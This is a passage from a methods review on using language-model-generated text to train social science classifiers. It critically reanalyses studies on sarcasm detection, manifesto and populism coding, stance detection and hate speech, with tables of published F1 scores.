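Always keeping the highest-scoring of 20 texts has the same defect as a strict cut-off. In the example with three forms of sarcasm, 99.9% of sets of 20 contain at least one rhetorical question, so this rule would produce almost nothing but rhetorical questions. Deng and colleagues instead draw one of the 20 at random, with probabilities proportional to the ratios, which would keep the shares close to the 14% and 86% in the table.

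The study's models are all more than a year old, and most are small, so the strongest current models may be harder to detect. Its other main finding, which may hold for longer, is that toxicity and average word length still distinguished synthetic replies from real ones after optimisation, while the number of hashtags and emojis no longer did. Emotional tone was the hardest feature to imitate, and it matters for many of the constructs that social scientists study.

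### Realistic texts with the wrong label

A discriminator receives texts without their labels, so it can favour posts that lack the construct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 posts meant to be sarcastic, of which 800 are sarcastic and 200 are sincere complaints. The researcher has no labels for the real posts, so trains the discriminator to tell the synthetic posts from ordinary real ones, 5% of which are sarcastic. If the posts differ in no other way, the ratio p ÷ q is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 1/16, for sarcastic posts and 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, for sincere ones. An ideal discriminator would therefore score sarcastic posts 0.06 and sincere ones 0.83. A cut-off at 0.5 discards all 800 sarcastic posts and keeps the 200 complaints, all mislabelled as sarcastic.

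Adding 1,000 sincere synthetic posts to the discriminator's training data raises the score of the sarcastic synthetic posts only to 0.11. Exact resampling would not help either, because it would reproduce the 5% share of sarcasm among real posts but leave the wrong labels in place. The remedy is to compare synthetic posts only with real posts that have the same label. This requires labelled real posts, and the researcher may have turned to synthetic text to avoid needing them. A label check like that of Anaby-Tavor and colleagues would catch the complaints, but it also needs some labelled examples.

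Synthetic text can also be realistic in style but differ from human text in content. Before optimisation, replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest for Pagan and colleagues' discriminator to detect, but they were also among those that differed from human replies on the most categories of topic and emotion. A filter that selected for such replies would not bring the content closer to what people write.

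Filtering is less risky when the label comes from a reliable source and the filter only has to check the style. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied software that marks short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. High-scoring answers by students still learning English made up less than 1% of the data, and the software tended to mark such answers too low. GPT-4o took the content of good answers by other students and rewrote it in the style of English learners. A discriminator removed rewrites with an authenticity score of 0.6 or less, and for each question the team added 20 of the remaining rewrites to the training data. The labels were fairly safe because the content came from answers that human markers had already scored highly.

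The measure was how much the software widened the average score gap between the two groups of students, compared with human marking. On one question, the synthetic answers cut this excess from 0.0134 to 0.0012 without a filter and to 0.0009 with one. On another, they cut it from 0.0279 to 0.0154 without a filter and to 0.0079 with one. The filter also helped on a question where spot checks suggested that more of the rewrites were poor. However, most of the reduction came from adding synthetic answers, and the filter's extra gains are uncertain. In the second example, results varied by about 0.014 between training runs, nearly twice the improvement from filtering.

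Filtering can also be too strict. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025), which surveys filters based on human ratings, model confidence and similarity to the original text, notes that methods that keep some harder examples can outperform those that keep only the safest. Classifiers often learn most from cases near the boundary between two classes.

### Scoring a filtered dataset

The discriminator used to filter a dataset cannot also be used to test whether filtering made the dataset more realistic. If it removes every text that scores below 0.5, all the remaining texts score at least 0.5, so their believability is 100% by construction. This would be true even if the discriminator had learned something irrelevant, such as whether a post ends with a full stop.

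The example with three forms shows how misleading the score can be. After the cut-off, only rhetorical questions remain, and the original discriminator labels them all real, but the filtered set is still at a distance of 0.4 from real sarcasm. A new discriminator trained on the filtered texts and real posts could recognise exclamations and understatements as real and would be right 70% of the time.

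The new discriminator should also use real posts that played no part in building the filter. A filter keeps the synthetic texts it mistakes for real ones, and a second model trained on the same data is likely to repeat some of those mistakes. Pagan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing each reply with a random forest that had not seen that user's data and judging the results with a separate BERT model. The two classifiers may still rely on some of the same features.

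Veselovsky and colleagues measured the believability of their filtered dataset but warned that the score might not reflect faithfulness. The filtered grounded texts scored 56%, compared with 13% for the same kind of text without filtering, yet the sarcasm classifier trained on them was the worst in the study.

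## The sarcasm-detection case study

Veselovsky and colleagues compared grounding, taxonomy-based generation and filtering on one task, detecting sarcasm in tweets. The study is small, and ChatGPT wrote the synthetic texts in 2023, but all three methods start from the same real tweets. Majer and colleagues later used the same collection to test newer models, adding synthetic tweets to the real ones instead of replacing them.

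### Why sarcasm is hard to measure

Sarcasm is rare, making up under 1% of social media text according to Veselovsky and colleagues. It also depends on facts outside the text. "Great service as always" can be praise or a complaint, and a reader who doesn't know what happened in the shop can't tell which.

Abu Farha and colleagues describe the errors that different methods of labelling sarcasm introduce. Collecting posts tagged #sarcasm picks up posts that merely discuss sarcasm, and treating untagged posts as sincere mislabels sarcastic posts that have no tag. Collecting posts whose authors later wrote "I was being sarcastic" over-represents confusing sarcasm. Hiring annotators avoids these problems, but their labels record what they perceive, which may differ from what the author intended.

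The gap between intended and perceived sarcasm is large. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), Jang and Frassinelli recount that models trained on outsiders' labels fell from an F-score of 0.75 to 0.33 when researchers tested them on the writers' own labels. Perceived sarcasm suits a study of how readers react to a post, and intended sarcasm a study of what writers mean. A prompt for "a sarcastic tweet" doesn't specify which kind to produce, though a model will probably write sarcasm that readers can recognise from the text alone.

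### Tweets labelled by their own authors

The dataset that Abu Farha and colleagues built for the SemEval-2022 competition records whether writers intended their tweets to be sarcastic. They recruited native English speakers on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and asked each for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets from their own accounts. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, which kept people from posting one for the survey. Participants also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it sincerely. A trained annotator then removed tweets that were unlikely to be sarcastic or had uninformative explanations, so the dataset still depends partly on how an outsider perceived the tweets.

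| English texts | Sarcastic | Not sarcastic | Share sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tweets | 867 | 2,601 | 25% |
| Training tweets plus the sincere rewrites | 867 | 3,468 | 20% |
| Test texts | 200 | 1,200 | 14% |

Veselovsky and colleagues write that the training set has over 2,000 sarcastic tweets, but the task paper reports 867. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, also counts 867 in the same data. Veselovsky and colleagues may have mistakenly used the number of non-sarcastic tweets, which is 2,601.

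These tweets proved hard to classify in the competition. In English, 43 teams tried to detect sarcasm, and Abu Farha and colleagues ranked them by F1 on the sarcastic class. The winners scored 0.605 by combining three large classifiers and adding other public datasets, while a standard BERT classifier scored 0.348. Labelling every test text sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.25, because only 200 of the 1,400 were sarcastic, and 15 teams did worse than that.

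Teams did much better when they saw each sarcastic text beside its sincere rewrite and had to pick the sarcastic one. The best team was right 87% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the BERT baseline. The rewrite states what the author meant, which a reader of a single tweet has to guess.

### How Veselovsky and colleagues ran the comparison

The team split the labelled tweets into training and test sets and discarded the training labels. ChatGPT then wrote new training data. With the simple prompt, it produced ten random sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts at a time, and the team repeated the request 500 times. With grounding, the prompt contained one real tweet and asked for ten texts. Each prompt had a sarcastic and a non-sarcastic version, so ChatGPT wrote texts of both classes from every real tweet and the synthetic data were balanced.

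To increase variety, the team applied two penalties for repetition. The frequency penalty lowered a token's score by 0.5 for each time it had already appeared, and the presence penalty lowered it by another 0.4 if it had appeared at all. Together, they cut the likelihood of a token that had appeared twice to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, relative to unused tokens (e to the power −1.4 is 0.25). ChatGPT wrote the ten texts in a single reply, so the penalties pushed later texts away from the wording of earlier ones, which may partly explain why the later texts were more varied.

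The team chose the methods to correct faults that three of its members had found by reading real and generated texts. The team tested the taxonomy and the filter only in combination with grounding, so the study does not show what either does alone.

The team fine-tuned E5-base, a small embedding model, on each dataset for ten passes through the data. They tested each classifier on held-out real labelled tweets. They also trained E5-base on the real labels and had ChatGPT label the test tweets directly.

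### What the scores show

The first three columns of numbers below are the published results, and the last two are calculated from them. Labeling every test tweet "not sarcastic" gave 77% accuracy, so 23% of the tweets were sarcastic. Given that share, accuracy and macro-F1 together determine how many sarcastic tweets a classifier caught and how many ordinary ones it wrongly flagged. Because the published scores are rounded, the calculated figures could be off by a few points.

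| Training data for the classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Believability | Sarcastic tweets caught | Ordinary tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 10% | 11% |
| Grounding (similar texts) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 33% | 23% |
| Grounding (rewrites) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 27% | 17% |
| Grounding and taxonomy | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 21% | 19% |
| Grounding and filtering | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 85% (or 35%) | 90% (or 75%) |
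| Real tweets with their labels | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 37% | 18% |
| *No training:* all "not sarcastic" | 0.77 | 0.43 | – | 0% | 0% |
| *No training:* ChatGPT labels directly | 0.60 | 0.59 | – | 83–100% | 46–52% |

The classifier trained on synthetic text from simple prompting learned nothing useful, flagging sarcastic and ordinary tweets at the same rate. A program that flagged a random tenth of the tweets would have a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

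Grounding raised macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.55, closing about 58% of the 0.12 gap between simple prompting and real data. Similar texts and rewrites scored the same, although rewrites led to fewer false alarms and more misses. In both cases the classifier flagged sarcastic tweets about 10 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, compared with about 19 points when trained on real data.

Adding the taxonomy to grounding lowered the classifier's macro-F1 to 0.51, only slightly better than chance. Veselovsky and colleagues blame the equal weights they gave to the different forms of sarcasm. The competition's category counts support this explanation.

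Filtering did far worse than simple prompting, at 0.26 against 0.48, even though the study's abstract says that all three strategies improved the classifiers. The filtering scores fit either a classifier that labelled nearly nine tweets in ten sarcastic or one that was wrong about most tweets in both classes. The study includes no confusion matrix to show which occurred. In either case, the classifier flagged ordinary tweets more often than sarcastic ones, so its labels were worse than random.

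The team calls this result surprising, since other researchers had filtered successfully, and suggests a better discriminator might help. The filter may also have favoured sincere texts mislabelled as sarcastic, which would train a classifier to label ordinary tweets as sarcastic. Removing more non-sarcastic than sarcastic texts could have the same effect by unbalancing the classes, but the team doesn't report how many texts of each class survived.

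Even the classifier trained on real data performed poorly. It found 37% of the sarcastic tweets and was less accurate than labeling every tweet sincere. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that E5 is too small for the task. ChatGPT's direct labels had nearly the same macro-F1 (0.59, compared with the classifier's 0.60), but ChatGPT found at least four-fifths of the sarcastic tweets and flagged about half of the ordinary ones. The difference between those two rates is 37 to 49 points for ChatGPT and 19 for the classifier, so ChatGPT separated the two kinds of tweet much better, though it labeled too many tweets sarcastic.

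Excluding the filtered data, whose believability score is circular, the taxonomy produced the most believable texts, but grounding produced the best classifier. By the bound given earlier, the total variation distance between synthetic and real text was at least 0.91 for simple prompting, 0.82 and 0.80 for the two kinds of grounding, and 0.75 for the taxonomy. A classifier trained on text that was still easy to recognise as synthetic therefore scored only 0.05 below one trained on real text.

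### How firm the numbers are

The study's text gives an accuracy of 0.72 for the baseline that labels everything "not sarcastic", but its results table gives 0.77. The table's figure is probably right, because an accuracy of 0.72 would imply a macro-F1 of 0.42, and both the text and the table report 0.43. The macro-F1 for the other baseline, ChatGPT's direct labels, is 0.60 in the text and 0.59 in the table, a difference too small to affect the conclusions.

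A more serious limitation is that each score appears to come from a single training run, and the study gives neither error bars nor the size of the test set. The test set is 23% sarcastic, which is closer to the 25% in the competition's training tweets than to the 14% in the official test set, so the team probably held back some of the training tweets for testing. If they held back a fifth, about 700 tweets, the choice of tweets alone would make each macro-F1 uncertain by about 0.04 either way.

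The gain from simple prompting to grounding is probably real. The gaps between grounding and the taxonomy (0.04) and between grounding and real data (0.05) could be noise, so the 58% figure is rough. Scores also vary between training runs. When Majer and colleagues trained a similar classifier on related data five times, its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.07.

Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that synthetic data could be a cheap alternative to human annotation, and that a few real examples could be enough to start from. Their experiment only partly supports the first claim, since ChatGPT labelled the tweets better than any classifier trained on its texts. The experiment does not test the second claim, because the grounded prompts drew on the whole training portion.

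### Adding synthetic tweets to real ones

Majer and colleagues used two of the competition's six categories, sarcasm in the narrow sense and irony, and treated each as a separate task. Combining the training and test sets gave them 893 sarcastic and 175 ironic tweets. They added an equal number of randomly chosen non-sarcastic tweets to each group, for totals of 1,786 and 350.

The study compared 16 ways of generating tweets by running eight prompts on each of two models, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Each prompt contained one or three real tweets and asked for three new tweets per example. Half the prompts added a definition, and half added advice on style, such as loose grammar, occasional emojis and fewer stock words like "love" and "amazing".

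The classifier was BERTweet, a model pre-trained on tweets. Its average F1 over five training runs on real tweets alone was 0.70 for sarcasm and 0.68 for irony. Majer and colleagues report that adding synthetic tweets improved performance by up to 15% for sarcasm and 10% for irony. They also report that performance levelled off once synthetic tweets made up about half of the training set. Their curves stop at half, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding more.

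The scores for individual set-ups are more modest. With as many synthetic tweets as real ones, the best set-up for sarcasm scored 0.754, a gain of 0.054 over the 0.70 from real tweets alone. Only eight of the 15 distinct set-ups in the table beat 0.70, and the average was 0.71. For irony, the best set-up scored 0.78, which matches the stated gain, and the average was 0.72. The best result of 16 is also probably partly due to luck, because Majer and colleagues chose it by its score on the test tweets.

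To find out why the gains were limited, the researchers tracked how BERTweet's confidence in each tweet's correct label changed over three passes through the data. They classed tweets with consistently high confidence as easy to learn. For every prompt, a larger share of the synthetic tweets than of the real ones was easy to learn. Many synthetic tweets therefore repeated patterns the classifier had already learned.

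The study's design may explain some of this. The prompts asked only for ironic or sarcastic tweets, and the neutral tweets in the later annotation test were all real, so the synthetic tweets seem to have all been in one class. A classifier could then label them correctly by recognising machine-written text, which would not help it classify real tweets.

The synthetic tweets were also less varied. Majer and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of tweets, and found 0.90 for the real sarcastic tweets and 0.77 to 0.86 for the synthetic sets. More diversity did not mean a better classifier. For Llama, prompts with only the advice on style gave the most diverse tweets (0.855) and the worst F1 (0.637), while a prompt with only the definition gave the least diverse tweets (0.787) and the best F1 (0.744). The synthetic tweets also used more emotional language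 than the real ones and fewer words about thinking, such as those expressing certainty or cause.

### What human readers made of the tweets

Majer and colleagues then asked twelve volunteers, who all work in language technology, to judge tweets. In one test, the volunteers labelled 350 tweets as ironic, sarcastic or neutral without knowing that some were synthetic. Three volunteers labelled each tweet.

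| 70 tweets of each kind | Labelled ironic | Labelled sarcastic | Labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real irony | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Real sarcasm | 19 | 27 | 24 |
| Synthetic irony | 27 | 15 | 28 |
| Synthetic sarcasm | 28 | 36 | 6 |

The annotators' accuracy ranged from 0.25 for real irony to 0.52 for synthetic sarcasm. Majer and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 0.5, but with three labels, random guessing is right a third of the time. The annotators did worse than that only on real irony.

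The annotators took 50 of the 140 real ironic and sarcastic tweets (36%) for plain statements, which shows how often readers miss an author's intent. They took only six of the 70 synthetic sarcastic tweets (9%) for plain statements. This difference matters more than the confusion between irony and sarcasm, because a classifier trained on such synthetic tweets learns obvious sarcasm and will tend to miss the kind that human readers also miss.

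The pattern did not hold for irony, where annotators took 28 synthetic and 26 real tweets for neutral. This may be because the definition of irony doesn't require an obvious target, or because the model wrote some tweets that were not ironic. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The annotators then judged whether 280 other tweets were written by humans or machines. They labelled 81% of the real sarcastic tweets and 46% of the synthetic ones as human. For irony, the figures were 77% and 49%. The gaps imply total variation distances of at least 0.35 and 0.28. These bounds are lower than those from Veselovsky and colleagues' discriminator, but people are usually weaker discriminators than trained software, and these annotators often disagreed with each other (Fleiss' κ of 0.14, where 0 is chance). A single reader's judgement is therefore not much use for choosing which tweets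 to keep.

Shroff found a parallel in sentiment analysis. He had two small models paraphrase 5,000 restaurant and service reviews while preserving the sentiment, then ran a classifier trained on tweets over the originals and the paraphrases. Its accuracy was 82.2% on the originals and 86.0% and 88.0% on the two models' paraphrases. He attributes the gain to the models removing the reviewers' quirks. A researcher who tests a sarcasm classifier on synthetic tweets is likely to overrate it for the same reason.

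### Why the two studies' scores do not compare

Majer and colleagues' score of 0.754 is not directly comparable with the 0.55 that Veselovsky and colleagues reported three years earlier, so the difference does not show that synthetic text improved by 0.20. Majer and colleagues' classifier also trained on real tweets, while Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier saw none. The studies used different text-generating models, classifiers and definitions of sarcasm. Majer and colleagues left out satire, rhetorical questions and the other categories, except where a tweet had more than one label.

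The scores are not directly comparable. Veselovsky and colleagues report macro-F1 on tweets of which 23% are sarcastic. Majer and colleagues report F1 on balanced data and do not say whether they average it over classes. Class balance alone changes F1. For example, the E5 classifier trained on real tweets caught 37% of the sarcastic tweets and flagged 18% of the others, for an F1 of 0.38 on the sarcastic class. With the same error rates on a balanced test set, it would score 0.48.

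Results can be compared fairly only within each study. In the older study, synthetic text alone provided about half the benefit of real labels. In the newer one, adding synthetic text to about 1,430 real training tweets raised the score in some set-ups and lowered it in others.

### How newer models label sarcasm without training

A researcher who can have a language model label tweets directly may not need a classifier or synthetic data to train one. ChatGPT already did better this way in 2023. *SEVADE* (2025) compares newer models on four collections of text: two of posts from online debates, one of lines from television shows and one of tweets with hashtags such as #irony. GPT-5, given only instructions, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.72. RoBERTa, trained on 552 to 5,216 real labelled texts from each collection, averaged 0.70, and GPT-4o averaged 0.68. On the tweets, GPT-5 scored 0.72 and RoBERTa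 0.69.

Synthetic training data usually serve as a cheap approximation to real labelled text. If a model with no task-specific training data already matches a classifier trained on real labels, a small classifier trained on synthetic text can be more accurate than that model only if it also beats the classifier trained on real text.

Sarcasm in video is a partial exception. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested models that process sound and images as well as words. The best model not trained for the task, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had macro-F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.65 on two datasets, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for the best conventional trained classifiers.

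These results probably understate what current models can do. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and some recent studies use even older models for comparison. *Focus on What You Need* (October 2026) compares its method with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4V.

Models tend to label too many texts sarcastic, so a high score does not mean that a model can measure how common sarcasm is. GPT-4V caught 97% of the sarcastic posts in that study, but only 59% of the posts it flagged were sarcastic. In *SarcasmBench* (2024), which used 299 texts from the SemEval-2022 collection, Llama 3 8B caught every sarcastic text, but only 13% of the texts it flagged were sarcastic, meaning it labelled nearly everything sarcastic. GPT-4 had an F1 of 39.8% on the same texts. In *RAM-SD* (2026), a multi-agent system built on GPT-4o made fewer errors on tweets than simpler methods, but 97% of its errors were false alarms.

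If 1% of a platform's posts are sarcastic, a model that catches all of them but wrongly flags half of the rest, as ChatGPT did in 2023, would label about 50% of all posts sarcastic. A classifier trained on balanced synthetic data also tends to overestimate the share, because half of its training examples are sarcastic.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reports that the 15 top-ranked models recognised 94% to 100% of a set of "hard sarcasm" posts. This measures recall, which does not count false alarms, and scores this high suggest that the posts were much clearer than tweets labelled as sarcastic by the people who wrote them.

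In the case study, labelling 50,000 posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $5.10, or about $100 per million. At that price, labelling five million posts would cost around $500, so saving money is a weak reason to generate synthetic data and train a small classifier. Researchers have a stronger reason if they need the most expensive models, want a classifier they can archive so that others can repeat the analysis, or cannot send the posts to an outside company.

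### Where real examples help most

Real tweets used to ground a generation prompt could instead serve as examples in a prompt that labels tweets, provided someone has labelled them. RAM-SD retrieves three sarcastic and three non-sarcastic examples that resemble the text being classified and adds them to the prompt, which raised macro-F1 on tweets from 0.81 to 0.87. In SarcasmBench, two labelled examples raised GPT-4's F1 on the SemEval-2022 texts from 39.8% to 52.3%. In Majer and colleagues' study, two examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's sarcasm score from 0.56 to 0.73 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's from 0.37 to 0.73. Both models scored above the 0.71 average of the classifiers trained on real and synthetic tweets, and close to the best classifier's 0.754.

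Examples can also mislead a model. RAM-SD wrongly labelled some tweets as sarcastic partly because the examples it retrieved had the same hashtags and @mentions as the tweets, not the same intention. In one case, it retrieved mocking tweets about other users' accounts, then labelled a remark about people who refer to themselves in the plural as sarcastic with 85% confidence.

A researcher with unlabelled tweets could also have ChatGPT label them instead of rewriting them, then train the classifier on those labels. Neither Veselovsky and colleagues nor Majer and colleagues tested this option. The texts would be real, and only the labels could be wrong. Grounded rewriting would still have an advantage where sarcasm is so rare that labelling thousands of real tweets yields only a handful of sarcastic ones.

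Small classifiers get much of their signal from surface wording, which may explain why synthetic tweets can train a usable classifier at all. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a logistic regression on word frequencies scored an F1 of 0.66 on ironic tweets, compared with 0.69 for a fine-tuned language model.

Results are weakest for telling kinds of sarcasm apart. Veselovsky and colleagues suggested that taxonomy prompts could supply training data for detecting hyperbole, satire and other forms separately. In the 2022 competition, the best macro-F1 for naming the six categories was 0.163, though Abu Farha and colleagues think noisy labels partly explain the low score. Newer models also struggle. *Sarc7* (2025), which uses a different list of seven types, found that for every type except deadpan, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common wrong answer was "deadpan". A model that can't distinguish the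 forms may not write them reliably on request either, so researchers who generate text by type should have people check a sample of each.

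## Synthetic text as training data for other constructs

Sarcasm is an unusually hard test, so synthetic text might do better on other constructs. The strongest claim for synthetic text is that it can replace real training data, meaning that a classifier trained only on synthetic text labels real text about as well as the same classifier trained on an equal amount of real labelled text. Where replacement fails, adding synthetic text to real data (augmentation) can still work, because the real texts supply what the synthetic ones lack. Having a language model label the corpus directly is now an alternative to both.

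### Replacement in party manifestos

Halterman's 2025 article has the cleanest test of whether synthetic text can replace real data. He had GPT-3.5 write statements for the ten most common policy categories in the Manifesto Project's data, using the codebook's description of each. For each category, he trained one classifier on synthetic statements and another on the same number of real ones, then tested both on real sentences that the project's coders had labelled.

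| Manifesto category | F1, synthetic training text | F1, real training text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture: positive | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Agriculture and farmers: positive | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Freedom and human rights | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Welfare state expansion | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Political corruption | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Economic orthodoxy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Market regulation | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
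| Incentives: positive | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Sustainability: positive | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Underprivileged minority groups | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Halterman describes the synthetic version as performing almost as well on each category. That is generous, since it did worse on all ten and averaged 0.58 against 0.67. Its score was lower by about a seventh on average and by a third in the worst category. Birkenmaier and colleagues found a similar gap on British manifestos.

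His main application was populism, for which he had no labelled sentences in most of the languages he wanted to study. He based his prompts on a definition by the political scientist Cas Mudde, in which populism sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite. GPT-3.5 then wrote 5,357 populist sentences for parties in 27 European countries, in 22 languages. It also wrote 36,509 non-populist ones, including attacks on rival parties and complaints about unemployment, so that the classifier would not label every grievance as populist.

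The classifier had an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro-F1 of 0.76 on 409 English sentences for which Halterman collected hand labels. Labelling every sentence "not populist" would have given an accuracy of 0.83. On the populist class, precision was 0.66, recall 0.55 and F1 0.60. Halterman oversampled sentences with the highest and lowest classifier scores, so these rates do not apply to the whole corpus, and he did not test the other 21 languages. The classifier's macro-F1 on held-back synthetic sentences was 0.85, so the synthetic test set again overstated its performance.

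The prompts may also have shaped what the classifier recognises. A prompt described a populist party as one that "believes that politics is corrupted by self-interested elites" and big business. One of the three sentences the classifier scored highest in the UK Independence Party's manifestos was "Politics is corrupted by self-interest and big business." The sentence is plainly populist, but a party that expressed the same idea in words less like the prompt's might score lower.

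The classifier found no populist sentence in the 2013 manifesto of Italy's Northern League, although a standard list of populist parties includes the League for that year. Halterman read the whole manifesto and found no sentence that clearly met the definition either, so the apparent mistake is defensible. The classifier measures rhetoric in a text, and a party can leave populist rhetoric out of its manifesto but use it at rallies.

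### Adding synthetic text to real labels

A researcher with 500 labelled texts can pay people to label 4,500 more or have a model write them. Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023), in *The Parrot Dilemma*, compared these options on ten social science tasks. They kept at most 5,000 training texts per task and set aside 10% as a base. For each base text, GPT-4 or Llama 2 wrote nine similar ones with the same label. They then trained E5-base, the small model from the sarcasm study, on the base plus either the synthetic texts or the remaining human-labelled texts. The table gives macro-F1 on real test texts.

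| Task | All human labels | 10% human, rest by GPT-4 | 10% human, rest by Llama 2 | GPT-4 labels directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Hyperbole | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Empathy | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Condescension | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Offensive language (Danish) | 0.78 | 0.57 | – | 0.72 |
| Intimacy (6 classes) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
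| Politeness | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Same side of an argument | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Emotions (13 classes) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Social dimensions (9 classes) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Classifiers trained on human labels scored higher than those trained on the better synthetic set on six of the ten tasks, by 0.01 to 0.21. Llama 2 wrote no usable offensive text in Danish. Two of the four exceptions, politeness and same-side arguments, are the smallest datasets, and the score of 0.35 on same-side arguments is about what a program gets by giving every pair the same answer. The other two, emotions and social dimensions, have many classes, some of them rare. Møller and colleagues conclude that synthetic text helps most on such tasks. Random guessing among the 13 emotions would score at most 0.08, but the best classifier scored only 0.19, which is too low to be a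 usable measurement.

Rare classes benefit because of how a classifier weighs evidence. For a rare event such as police making an arrest, Bayes' rule gives

odds(arrest | text) = share ÷ (1 − share) × P(text | arrest) ÷ P(text | no arrest).

If 0.45% of training sentences describe arrests, the odds that a sentence describes one are 1 to 221 before its wording is considered. A classifier that has learned these odds flags a sentence only if its wording is more than 221 times as likely in a report of an arrest as elsewhere, so it misses most arrests. In a balanced training set the odds are even, and the classifier flags a sentence if its wording is more likely in a report of an arrest than elsewhere. Møller and colleagues balanced their base sets by copying examples of the rarer classes before generating new texts from them. For example, if a base set has five texts expressing boredom and needs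 50, those five are copied until there are 50, and the model then writes 450 new texts from the copies.

Balancing the training data doesn't require synthetic text, because software can give each rare example more weight. Halterman's experiments on police violence separate the effect of balance from the effect of the synthetic text. He had GPT-2, a model from 2019, write about 1,600 news stories from headlines he composed, such as "Police round up activists in Gujarat". Other headlines, such as "Four killed in industrial accident", produced near misses. He could not use a discriminator to choose the generation settings, because the events are so rare that the most realistic stories might contain none of them.

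With extra weight on the rare class, adding the synthetic stories to 100 to 500 hand-labelled examples gave a better classifier than 1,000 hand-labelled examples alone. Adding them to 1,000 hand-labelled examples helped only slightly. Without the weights, the stories improved the scores much more, so much of their value in an ordinary pipeline comes from balancing the classes. But weighting cannot add variety. A random sample of 1,000 sentences would contain four or five arrests, and counting each one 221 times gives the classifier no new examples of how arrests are reported.

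The synthetic stories save the researcher 500 to 900 annotations, or roughly three to nine hours of work at the pace Halterman gives. Active learning saves some of the same labour. When Halterman simulated active learning from a single positive example, it was a strong baseline, and synthetic text improved on it only modestly.

Balancing the training data makes the classifier flag too many real texts, as it does with sarcasm. The researcher can multiply the classifier's odds by the true ratio of positive to negative texts, if that is known, or choose a new cut-off on a random sample of labelled real sentences.

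### Stance, hate speech and mental health

Stance detection determines whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal, and each new proposal starts without labeled comments. Wagner, Ziegele and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection*, used German-language comments by Swiss election candidates. They first trained BERT on real comments about other questions, then had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write up to 1,000 comments for and against each of ten new questions. Further training on these raised the average F1 from 0.693 to 0.723. Training on comments about the wrong question left it at 0.694, so the gain came from the subject matter and not from more training on political argument.

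BERT had already learned what support and opposition look like from real comments on other questions, so synthetic text replaced only the question-specific part of its training. Adding hand labels for real comments that fell between the two sides raised F1 to 0.754, and with a quarter of the comments labeled, the classifier beat one trained on all of them. With 1,000 synthetic comments, choosing which real comments to label at random worked better than choosing the ambiguous ones. The test comments number about 1,200 in all, so differences of 0.03 are uncertain.

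*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, on hate speech. Eight language models wrote in the voices of 2,285 imagined people about 34 identity groups. Half of the prompts asked for negative views, but negative views are not always hate speech, so six automated judges voted on the label for each text. They classified 13.9% of the 791,283 texts as hate speech. The team then drew a balanced training set of 67,452 from these texts.

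DeBERTa, a small classifier with 184 million parameters, averaged an F1 of 77.5% on four benchmarks after training on this set alone. Language models wrote the text in one of those benchmarks, and averaging the other three separately changes the comparison.

| Method | F1 on three benchmarks of human posts | F1 on the model-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, synthetic training text only | 73.7% | 88.9% |
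| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, labelling directly | 78.4% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelling directly | 78.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, labelling directly | 75.2% | 89.0% |

On human posts, the classifier trained on synthetic text scored 3.4 points lower than the one trained on existing datasets. The gap is small, but the comparison does not strictly test whether synthetic text can replace real data, because the two classifiers differ and some of the 13 datasets may overlap with the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues do not report DeBERTa's score after training on an equal amount of real text.

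Splitting the benchmarks the same way also weakens their result on augmentation. Further training on the synthetic set raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's average across all four benchmarks from 78.5% to 79.0%, but lowered its average on the three human benchmarks from 77.1% to 76.3%. Another detector already trained on a large hate speech dataset stayed at 73.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model without such training, gained 7.7 points on the human posts. The synthetic text therefore helped there only for the model with little prior training on labelled hate speech.

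Increasing the variety of the training texts improved results more than increasing their number. With 2,000 texts, moving from one target group and one generating model to 34 groups and eight models raised the average score across four benchmarks from 64.5% to 72.6%. Using over 30 times as many texts added only about five more points.

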